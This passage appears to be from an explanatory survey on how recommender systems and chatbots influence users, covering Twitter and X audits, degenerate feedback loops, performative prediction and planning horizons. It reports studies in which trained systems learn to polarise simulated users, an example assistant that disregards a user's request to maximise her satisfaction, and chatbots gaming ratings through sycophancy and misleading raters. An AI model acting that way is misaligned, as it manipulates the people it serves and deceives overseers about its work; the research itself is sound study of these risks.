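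Session length also doesn't show how the platform achieved it. If content has no moreishness but holds the considered self's interest for an average of 14 items instead of 10, the session is worth 7. At p = 4/5 the session is worth 1, but the platform records 14 items in both cases.

Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so it is not always bad for people. If v rises by 0.4p in the example, the session's value to the user rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 1/2. It then falls even as engagement keeps rising, and reaches zero when p is about 0.9 and the session is nearly 19 items long.

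According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the most engaging content can differ from the best content in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may take longer while giving less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement is close to the best a platform can do for its users. They suggest several ways to tell which situation a platform is in, such as asking users how long they had wanted to stay or checking whether fewer users turn up as sessions lengthen.

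The users in this model never change, and the platform exploits an inconsistency they already had. A system can therefore bypass people's judgement, and in the broader sense manipulate them, without shifting their preferences. This conclusion depends on treating the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues openly adopt that view, but someone who spent an evening watching silly videos may later decide it was worthwhile.

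### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines how far engagement and stated wishes diverge on a real platform. The researchers audited Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They judged the emotions in each tweet, reported their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether it attacked the other side.

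Milli and colleagues give the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings varied within the chronological feed. Compared with that feed, the engagement ranking selected tweets that were more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the opposing political group (0.24). The people who wrote these tweets sounded angrier (0.47), and the difference was larger among political tweets (0.75). Readers felt worse about the opposing group after reading the ranked tweets (0.17). They also felt more of every emotion the survey asked about, including happiness.

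Participants said they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall (0.06), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets (0.18). Engagement was therefore a weak proxy for what people say they want in general, and it failed on politics, where it also amplified the most anger.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and was less partisan and less hostile. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed, and readers' feelings about the two groups did not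 differ significantly between the two feeds. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a more pleasant feed that confirms what they already believe. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell substantially without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

The pool of tweets was small, and engagement ranking had chosen about half of it, so a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might get a different result. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit was also a snapshot of each feed, so it shows what the ranking selected and how people immediately reacted, but not whether anyone changed as a result.

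*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same platform, compared the feed with people's general values. The researchers asked 715 users in the United States about values such as tradition, caring and independence, and used a language model to label the values in the posts available to them. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their own values fairly well (an average rank correlation of 0.30), but the values that the ranking promoted from among those posts correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

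Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted content that agreed with their values, but often replied to argue. X's ranking can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The explanation is plausible but rests on only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say nobody has yet tested it causally.

### From clicks to predicted long-term value

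Platforms have known about these gaps for years and have repeatedly replaced one proxy with another. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. A viewer who abandons a video with a misleading title after five seconds adds a full click but only five seconds of watch time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube reported that clicks fell at first but that more users stayed in the long run. Watch time still doesn't measure whether people were glad they watched. In the two-selves model, minutes watched after the considered self wanted to leave count the same as the minutes before.

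Many platforms then added quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is viewing it. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook did the opposite, removing some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, with about 0.4% more views, but after two years they were less active. Short tests of engagement can therefore be misleading even about long-run engagement. However, quality scores are based on what raters or the company consider good, which may not be what a particular viewer values.

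Five of the seven platforms at the workshop surveyed viewers directly, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" A platform can survey a random sample, so the most active users do not dominate the answers as they do clicks. But few people see a survey, so platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation. A ranker that maximises predicted answers optimises a proxy for a proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to both. An answer given straight after a video also leaves out what the person will think of it next month. Thumbs-up ratings for chatbots have the same limitation.

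More recent work tries to predict whether people will come back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that designers cannot simply reward return visits, because these are rare, happen late, and are never due to a single recommendation alone. The paper therefore looks for behaviour on one day that precedes a lasting move from low to higher use. Several shallow signals, including clicks, were positively associated with that move, but the association turned negative once the analysis controlled for how much content each user had seen. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied content remained positively associated with it.

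These are correlations in past data. People who save items may be people who would have returned anyway. If so, persuading others to save more would not bring them back, which would be an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law. A return visit also does not show why someone returned. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, it is good evidence that the person values the app, because the considered self decides whether to open it. But they acknowledge that their model omits habit, and habit can bring people back to something they would rather give up. Rewarding a system for return visits also lengthens its horizon, which gives any change in the user more time to increase the reward.

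### Satisfying people and making them easier to satisfy

Suppose a company solved all these problems and could measure exactly how much each user's considered self valued every session. A system scored on that value could no longer gain by hooking people, but it could still gain by lowering their standards or making the rest of their lives less appealing. In the example above, a session with no moreishness was worth 5. If the same items came to seem worth 2 each instead of 1.5, the session would be worth 10. If instead the alternative use of their time fell in value from 1 to 0.8, the session would be worth 7. In both cases the measurement would be correct, even though the content was no better.

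*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her request and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, and a survey would accurately record that, even though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

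## Feedback loops that change people without any planning

Alice's assistant soothed her because training had rewarded it for doing so. A system can also change people steadily when training doesn't reward the change. A myopic recommender, for example, is scored only on the immediate result of each action. It shows a user the item it predicts they are most likely to click on. Seeing the item changes the user slightly, and the system logs their reaction. Engineers periodically retrain the model on these logs. The new model then chooses items that fit the changed user, and those items change the user again.

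As an illustration, suppose a user clicks on items about topic A with probability 0.55 and on items about topic B with probability 0.54. Call these figures the user's interest in each topic. The system always shows the favoured topic, and each exposure closes 10% of the gap between the user's interest in it and 1. After n exposures, interest in A is

1 − 0.45 × 0.9ⁿ,

which is 0.595 after one exposure and about 0.84 after ten. Interest in B is still 0.54. The system never looked ahead. It showed A each time because A was likelier to get the next click.

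A second user who starts with the two figures reversed ends up equally devoted to B, so a difference of one percentage point has become a difference of 30. Even a mistake by the model can start this process. If a user slightly prefers B, at 0.56, but a few chance clicks lead the model to favour A, a single exposure raises A to 0.595, and the user now prefers A. An analyst who sees in the log that the user clicked on A more and more often may conclude that the model had found the user's real taste rather than changed it.

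This depends on how people respond. If each exposure bored the user and cut their interest by 10%, A would fall to 0.495 after one item, and the same system would switch to B.

### Degenerate feedback loops

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, identify which responses to recommendations lead to runaway drift in a user's interests. In their model, interest in an item can rise or fall without limit, and they call it degenerate if its distance from the starting value grows without limit. They prove that this happens to an item the system keeps showing if each exposure changes interest by a limited amount, strong interest tends to grow, and strong dislike tends to deepen. They also define a weaker form, in which interest strays ever further at times but may come back. Interest that moved up or down on a coin flip would meet this weaker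 definition, so meeting it doesn't show that the feed reinforces anything.

On a scale with fixed ends, such as 0 to 1, degenerate interest approaches one of the ends, as in the example above. If each exposure instead moved interest 10% of the way to 0.7, interest would settle at 0.7 no matter how often the system showed topic A. The theorems do not establish which of these rules describes people.

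Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user with 100 available items, five of them on show at each of 5,000 steps. Interest in an item moved by up to 0.01 after each showing, depending on whether the user clicked. They compared five recommenders:

- The Optimal Oracle shows the items in which interest grows fastest, which maximises clicks over the long run.
- The Oracle knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the five highest.
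- Two learning systems estimate interests from clicks while trying out unfamiliar items.
- The last recommender picks items at random.

The Optimal Oracle changed the user fastest, followed by the Oracle, the two learning systems and finally random selection, which still caused drift. The Oracle does no planning, so accurate predictions about the present were enough to change the user quickly, and planning sped up the change further. Adding a little noise to the Oracle's choices also sped up the drift, because the Oracle then found items that reinforced interest more strongly. A steady supply of new items stopped the drift under random selection and both learning systems, but not under either oracle.

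These results compare designs for a simulated user whose interests the researchers programmed to drift. As they acknowledge, nobody can observe a real user's interests directly, so testing the assumption of drift requires a good substitute measure.

### Preferences that move toward liked items

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) assumes that how an item changes a person's tastes depends on whether the person likes it. The model represents the person's tastes and each item as arrows of equal length, with a dimension for each attribute, such as a film's genre. The person's liking for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which runs from −1 to 1. Seeing an item turns the person's arrow toward it if they like it and away if they dislike it, and stronger feelings cause larger turns. This assumption, known as biased assimilation,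 comes from research on how opinions polarise.

Suppose a system keeps showing a person one item they like only slightly, at 0.2, and the model's step size, which sets how far tastes move, is 0.1. Their liking rises to about 0.81 after 20 showings and 0.99 after 40. With enough showings, any item the person likes at all becomes a near-perfect match, so high ratings are weak evidence that a recommender chose well. If many people share a small catalogue and the system repeatedly shows each of them the closest item, people whose tastes start near the same item become alike. Dean and Morgenstern call this local loss of variety "mode collapse".

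Dean and Morgenstern also look for a way to recommend items without changing people's tastes. Always showing the item closest to a person's tastes fails, because those tastes drift toward it unless it matches them exactly. Drawing at random from a suitable mix of items around those tastes can hold them roughly in place, if the catalogue is varied enough and the person becomes less impressionable over time. Dean and Morgenstern note evidence that people tire of very similar content, which would work against the feedback loop in the model.

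### Stable and optimal predictions

Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a more general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if making it changes what it predicts. For example, a platform that expects people to like a video displays it prominently, which brings it clicks. The theory specifies only what data would result if the platform used a given model, and leaves open how people change.

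A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is measured on the data its own use produces. The paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin, and the made-up numbers here adapt that example to a feed. Half of the items are popular and half are unpopular. Without any influence from the platform, people click on popular items 60% of the time and on unpopular items 40% of the time. Each prediction the platform makes shifts the click rate by 0.3 times the prediction's distance from 50%, so predicting 60% for a popular item raises its click rate to 63%. The table gives the figures for popular items. The figures for unpopular items mirror these around 50%, with the same errors.

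| Model | Predicted click rate | Actual click rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, fitted before any influence | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable model, reached by retraining | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal model | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

Retraining moves the prediction from 60% to 63%, then to 63.9%, and on toward 64.3%. Nobody plans this change, as each new model is fitted to the latest data. The optimal model has a lower error even though it exaggerates. Exaggeration pushes click rates further from 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict, and this reduces the error by more than being wrong about the rate adds to it. Steering people can therefore reduce prediction error, as Russell's argument about predictable readers requires.

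Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if people's responses are weak enough relative to how sharply the error penalises a change in the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error of all, once each model's effects on people are counted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape outcomes and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from what happens, so the platform cannot detect the influence by checking forecasts against outcomes. Some predictions are meant to change the outcome, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of forecasting an illness in time to prevent it.

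Ordinary retraining uses past data, so it does not search for the optimal model. Hardt and colleagues point out that a firm can search for it by comparing models in live experiments, because each model's result then includes its effect on people.

A firm's performative power, its ability to change what its users do, limits what it can gain from this search. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 review, also titled *Performative Prediction*, describes an estimate of this power for online search. In experiments, consistently moving the top result down reduced its traffic by as much as 66%. If 80% of a shopping site's search referrals come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and the average reduction is a fifth smaller than 66%, then Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic.

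Competition weakens a firm's incentive to steer people, but it doesn't stop the feedback loop. Hardt and colleagues consider many firms with the same objective and equal shares of the users. As the number of firms grows, the market approaches a stable model, because no single firm can change people's behaviour enough to profit from it. People still respond to the combined effect of all the firms' models. If the firms colluded, they would together have a monopoly's power and would choose the optimal model instead.

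### A sleep-reminder campaign that increased late-night use

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign to reduce late-night viewing on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. It removed the boost for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed, so nobody received more than one boosted video, in a feed that typically contains about 400 videos a day.

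The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the rest, all active on the first day. About 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the second. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the first group and total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the many users who never received a reminder. Among people who received one because of the boost, late-night use rose by an estimated 93% and total use by an estimated 13.5%.

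The effects outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks before the difference faded, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Live-stream viewing, which the feed's ranking does not control, did not change significantly.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to what they call forced exploration. In their account, the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign produced the missing data, and the recommender adjusted the feed. Over the following eight weeks, games' share of users' recommendations rose by 3.9% and anime's by 2.5%, while books' share fell by 2.4%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment tended to gain the most.

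The main rival explanation is that the reminders acted as advertisements for celebrities. If so, Luo and colleagues would expect people to play recommended videos more often, with larger increases in categories more closely linked to celebrity content. The rate rose in almost every category, but the increases did not follow that pattern. They concede that the reminders may have made people keener on the platform generally, although the lack of any effect on live streams counts against this.

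The evidence for the mechanism is indirect, because the researchers did not observe the recommender's updates. Celebrity entertainment's share rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than that of games. The proposed mechanism should also produce the largest changes in users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences across exposure levels are not statistically significant. A change in when people watched might explain some of the shift, if late-night feeds usually contain more games and anime. But the comparison may also understate the effect, because the two groups being compared share a recommender, and what it learned from one could have altered the other's feed.

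The randomised comparison is strong evidence that the campaign increased use, and the changes in the feed make it plausible that the recommender's learning prolonged the effect. The experiment doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed. According to the researchers, the recommender uncovered a demand that already existed, which is closer to serving people than to changing them. The study did not measure users' well-being, so it doesn't show whether they were better off.

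### Whether unplanned drift is manipulation

Dean and Morgenstern aim to avoid manipulation by keeping people's preferences where they started, and they want to avoid swaying people unintentionally as well as intentionally. By that standard, the feed in the worked example manipulates its user. But because the baseline is the person's starting preferences, a feed that gradually interests someone in astronomy would also count as manipulative.

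Kenton's adaptation test separates the cases better. In the worked example, the system would still show topic A if exposure had no effect on the user, because 0.55 is more than 0.54, so its choice does not depend on its influence. Neither does the Oracle's, because it selects items by the user's current interest. The Optimal Oracle selects items by how fast that interest grows, so it would have no basis for choosing if people stopped changing. Both Oracles can narrow a person's interests, but only the Optimal Oracle uses that change to raise its score. It makes sense to call only that kind of case "manipulation" and to call the Oracle's drift a side effect, though it may be just as harmful.

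A company can turn the side effect into a means of raising engagement without altering the algorithm. If it runs several myopic models for months and keeps the one with the most engagement, it will tend to choose one that changes people in ways that make them click more. The company's choice then depends on how the models change people, even though none of them plans anything.

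## How the planning horizon affects influence

A myopic system can change people, but it gains nothing from planning to do so. A system with a longer horizon can gain, because its score includes what the changed person does later. By Theorem 1, a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive in one class of cases. Researchers disagree about whether shorter horizons are safer. Some recommend keeping systems myopic, while others have described influence incentives that exist with a horizon of a single step, or that disappear when the horizon grows.

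### Three effects of a longer horizon

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* reconciles these views by identifying three effects of a longer horizon:

- More kinds of influence become possible. If changing someone takes 20 steps, a system with a horizon of ten cannot carry out the whole change during training, so it cannot learn that the change pays. This is as true of teaching a difficult idea as of manipulation.
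- Slow influence has time to pay off. The feed in the break-even calculation needed 20 items to shift a reader's tastes and 52 to recover the lost clicks. With a horizon of 30 items it could make the shift, but would lose by it.
- Long-run costs become visible. If influence eventually drives people away, only a system whose horizon extends that far will count the loss.

Any combination of these effects can apply to a particular kind of influence, so no choice of horizon removes every influence incentive.

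Many systems have no fixed horizon and instead use a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of its value. With γ = 0 the system is myopic. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for 35% of its value and one 50 steps ahead for 0.5%. Suppose the feed in the break-even calculation runs indefinitely. Serving the reader is then worth 0.10/(1 − γ), and shifting their tastes is worth

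[0.02(1 − γ²⁰) + 0.15γ²⁰]/(1 − γ).

The second value is larger if γ²⁰ is more than about 0.615, which requires γ to be above 0.976. The same feed would therefore shift the reader's tastes with a discount factor of 0.99 but not with one of 0.9.

### A myopic feed that shows clickbait

The paper's clickbait example illustrates the third effect. The click rates below are invented, and in the example one misleading headline permanently disillusions the reader.

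| Reader | Clicks per ordinary item | Clicks per clickbait item |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Disillusioned | 0.04 | 0.06 |

A myopic feed shows whichever item is most likely to get the next click. A trusting reader has a 0.14 chance of clicking on clickbait and a 0.10 chance of clicking on ordinary news, so the feed shows clickbait. After that first item the reader trusts the feed less, and the chances fall to 0.06 for clickbait and 0.04 for ordinary news, so the feed keeps showing clickbait. Over 100 items it gets 6.08 clicks on average, whereas showing only ordinary news would have got 10.

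Looking one item further ahead changes this. Showing clickbait both times earns 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20, while showing ordinary news first and clickbait second earns 0.10 + 0.14 = 0.24, so the feed shows ordinary news. If it makes a new two-item plan after every item, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it.

With ordinary news as the inaction baseline, the myopic feed has an influence incentive and the more far-sighted one does not. However, disillusioning the reader is a side effect that lowers the myopic feed's later scores. Under Everitt's narrower test, a system has an incentive to influence a person only if it could score better by controlling that person's state, so the myopic feed has no incentive to disillusion anyone. The example shows that a myopic system can influence people harmfully, but not that it does so to raise its score.

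According to the paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon helps only if the harm eventually lowers the score. If readers regret what they read but click as often as before, optimising for clicks won't steer the feed away from such material.

### Incentives that ordinary training hides

Making a system myopic can also be harder than it looks. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study systems that can improve their results by changing the data they will receive. For example, a recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by learning to predict better, by changing its users' interests, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. They call an incentive hidden if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. A myopic training method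 can hide the incentive to change users, but the incentive still exists, and changing the method can reveal it.

Two "unit tests", which are very simple problems, check whether a training method keeps a system's incentive to make its later tasks easier hidden. In one, the system predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The most accurate prediction for the current step is zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other at the next step. The system fails the test if it learns to make that worse prediction now to make a later task easier.

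The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation stands for any investment in changing the environment, such as reshaping a user's tastes. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so a properly myopic agent should defect, and an agent that learns to cooperate fails the test.

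Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the inner one learns. They used population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The reward stayed the same, and each agent was still myopic, but large populations often learned to cooperate.

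The change comes from selection. An agent that has been cooperating scores 0, while one that has been defecting scores −0.5, so the outer process copies the cooperator. An agent that switches to defecting gains 0.5 for one step and then falls behind. The outer process therefore selects for the long-term benefit, which the inner process does not count. This can happen even when the outer process compares agents on one step's reward, because an agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before and is now receiving the benefit.

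That correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer process. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, again with a discount factor of zero. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. They had to choose particular starting conditions to get this result, and with others the agent always learned to defect.

Rotating the agents through separate copies of the environment, a remedy called context swapping, reduced failures nearly to the level of ordinary training. With swapping, an agent that cooperates improves the environment for the next agent, so its investment helps a competitor. The smallest populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time when selection happened at every step.

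### Selection in a simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to a user made users of that type more interested in similar articles. The more users liked the top article, the more likely they were to return. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. The researchers compared 20 networks trained separately with 20 under population-based training, which selected networks for accuracy.

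Selection made the networks accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users shifted faster too, usually until only one type was left. Better predictions could have caused some of this drift without any incentive, so the researchers compared networks of equal accuracy. Selection still produced more drift above 60% accuracy, but less below it. They concluded that only fairly strong learners could pick up the incentive.

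Context swapping had no significant effect on drift when combined with selection, and it slowed learning when used without selection. The researchers suggest that the copies of the environment became less alike as their users changed, so a network suited to one copy was no longer suited to the next. The same problem could arise with real people, who differ from the start.

The researchers programmed the simulated users to change under every recommender, so the finding is about how selection altered the speed and extent of that change. The finding also depended on starting with a fairly even mix of users and on the mix changing faster than individual users' interests.

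### User tampering in a simulated political feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examine a recommender that plans ahead by design. They start with a causal diagram of the recommendation problem that includes a hidden variable for the user's interests, because clicks alone do not reveal them. Two students may click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. They will probably react differently to an article about federal politics.

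The diagram shows the route to reward that designers want, in which a recommendation leads to a click, and a longer route, in which the recommendation first changes the user's interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward through the longer route. A system exploits tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. This resembles Kenton's adaptation test, but it compares the results of two training processes.

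To see whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper, they simulated a feed that shows a user 30 political posts in a row. Each post comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and each click earns the algorithm one point. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last post counts almost as much as a click on the first. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The simulation also includes a moderate left-wing user, a centrist, and two right-wing users who mirror the left-wing ones.

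The researchers built in one rule about how people change. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum click rate of 75%. The same rule applies to right-wing users, with the sides swapped. It deliberately simplifies a finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

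The recommender learned by Q-learning and settled on a three-part strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on but which polarised them. In the second half it mostly showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training. It mostly showed the centrist user centrist posts.

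A little polarisation is enough to make this worthwhile. The recommender gives up 0.3 expected clicks by showing the strong left user one right-wing post at the start. It recovers them if that post raises the click rate on the next 29 left-wing posts from 40% to just over 41%. Over 300 posts, a rise of about 0.1 percentage points would be enough. A myopic recommender that knew the user's tastes would never show the right-wing post.

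Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned strategy with a simple one that recommends posts at random for the first third of the session and then keeps to whichever source has done best. The simple strategy earned similar rewards, yet repeated training always led to tampering. They take this as evidence that an algorithm may settle on a harmful policy even when a safer one does about as well. The comparison is imperfect, because the simple strategy also polarises partisan users and benefits from it: its ten random posts include about three from the opposing side.

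### What these simulations can show

Simulations can show that a training method can find and use a way to influence people. Nobody programmed the political recommender to polarise its users, or told it that polarisation was possible. Simulations also let researchers change one feature of the training and hold everything else fixed, as Krueger and colleagues did with selection. Trying to polarise real people to test a recommender would be hard to justify ethically.

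Simulations cannot show that people respond as the simulated users do. In the simulated political feed, an opposing post never persuades anyone, polarisation never fades, and no user leaves in annoyance. The best strategy could be different if opposing posts moderated people's views, or if three in a row made them close the app. Even the recommender's restraint with the centrist follows from the rule, which applies only to partisans.

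The size of the problem also matters. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas the deep-learning versions used in industry may settle on a good policy that does not tamper. Their recommender had only three actions and could train on simulated users as often as necessary, while a commercial recommender chooses among millions of items and must find small, delayed effects in noisy data. The researchers say their simulation does more to show that tampering can occur than to explain how it would appear in a real system.

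### How far deployed recommenders plan

Companies have for years used recommenders that count future rewards. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe a reinforcement-learning system that YouTube used in production to choose among millions of videos, trained on logged clicks and viewing time. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a live YouTube experiment in which estimating the long-term value of recommendations significantly increased engagement. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports gains from a similar approach on a platform with around a billion users.

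One objection to the manipulation argument is that such systems are exceptions and most ranking is short-term prediction. Recent company papers partly support this. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) at the Russian technology company VK study retrieval, the stage that selects candidates for a ranking model to order. They write that companies typically train a common type of retrieval model on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next item a user will choose. They add that even OneRec and OxygenREC, two deployed systems that use reinforcement learning, in effect learn to match a ranking model's outputs instead of maximising long-term reward.

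The researchers' own music recommendation system plans only a short way ahead. It receives up to 1.1 points per track, with 1 for a like and up to 0.1 for the share of the track played. It maximises the total over one unbroken run of recommended tracks, with a discount factor of 0.9. If a recommendation changes a listener's taste in a way that raises scores next week, those later points don't count toward the total. The researchers tested the system on recorded data and with a model of user feedback, not on live listeners.

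"Long-term" can also describe a company's aim without describing how its model works. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) presents a ranker that Netflix built on a large language model, which scores the whole catalogue using a text description of a member's viewing history. The stated goal is to maximise expected long-term member utility, but the model handles one request at a time. It learns to give high scores to titles that members engaged with in ways Netflix values, such as watching for a long time or giving a thumbs-up. Netflix brings in its longer-term aims by giving some training examples more weight. The ranker outperformed the existing one in a large live test. It does not compare sequences of recommendations, so its training does not reward it for changing someone now to gain more viewing later.

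YouTube comes closer to the kind of planner that Kasirzadeh and Evans had in mind. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a YouTube ranking model that uses reinforcement learning to estimate the long-term value of each ordering of videos. Its reward combines signals from users' behaviour over a session. Such a model can learn that one video leads to more viewing later in the session, whether because it makes the next videos easier to choose or because it changes what the viewer wants.

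Russell's claim that deployed algorithms have learned to change people in order to increase their reward is therefore weakest for systems trained only to predict the next response. It is more plausible for systems like YouTube's, although the published work does not show that any of them has learned to do this. Companies also select models by their results over longer periods, so the ranking model's horizon is not the only one that matters.

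Wang and colleagues have automated part of that selection. Language-model agents propose changes to the ranking model, including new definitions of its reward, and screen them on past data. For example, one agent proposed that videos people share lead to longer viewing, and checked this against user logs. Another agent chooses which candidates to try on live users and ranks them by the company's main metrics, which can take days or weeks to respond. YouTube now uses several of the resulting changes. *AgentX* (2026) describes a similar process for an industrial recommender, with human review before deployment, and *RecHarness* (2026) lists other similar processes.

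Like the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, this arrangement has an inner process that trains the model and an outer one that selects for later results. The analogy is imperfect because population-based training copies whole networks, which gives it unusually direct control over what they have learned, while YouTube's agents change the model's design, training method and reward. The agents also have to stay within limits on other metrics. But if the same users stay with a candidate throughout a test, selection can favour candidates that change users' habits, as it can when a company chooses between myopic models.

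## Chatbots trained on users' approval

Companies train chatbots partly on approval, measured by ratings from paid raters or users. A chatbot has more ways than a recommender to win approval without deserving it, because it writes a new reply for each person and can adapt it to what they have just revealed about themselves, while a recommender chooses among existing items. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, use the term "feedback gaming" for getting good ratings without deserving them. The best-studied form is sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or good for them.

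### How a rating becomes a training signal

Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which one or more reward signals score the model's replies, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of those signals comes from a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict how people would rate a reply. Developers use it because asking a person to judge every reply would cost too much.

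Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities in this process:

- The oracle reward is what the developers really want, such as a correct answer.
- The human reward is the judgement of a person with limited time.
- The training reward is the reward model's prediction of that judgement.

Training directly raises only the training reward, which is the reward model's score for each reply. If replies improve, raters' approval rises with that score. But if raters tend to approve of long, confident or agreeable replies, the reward model learns to favour those too, and the chatbot can raise both its score and raters' approval without becoming more accurate. Training reinforces replies that solved the rater's problem as well as replies that only convinced the rater they had, so the chatbot can earn reward by changing the rater's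 impression.

In 2023, Anthropic researchers examined the ratings their company used for training and found that people, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic reply above a correct one. Williams and colleagues note that it is still unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the text a model first learned to predict.

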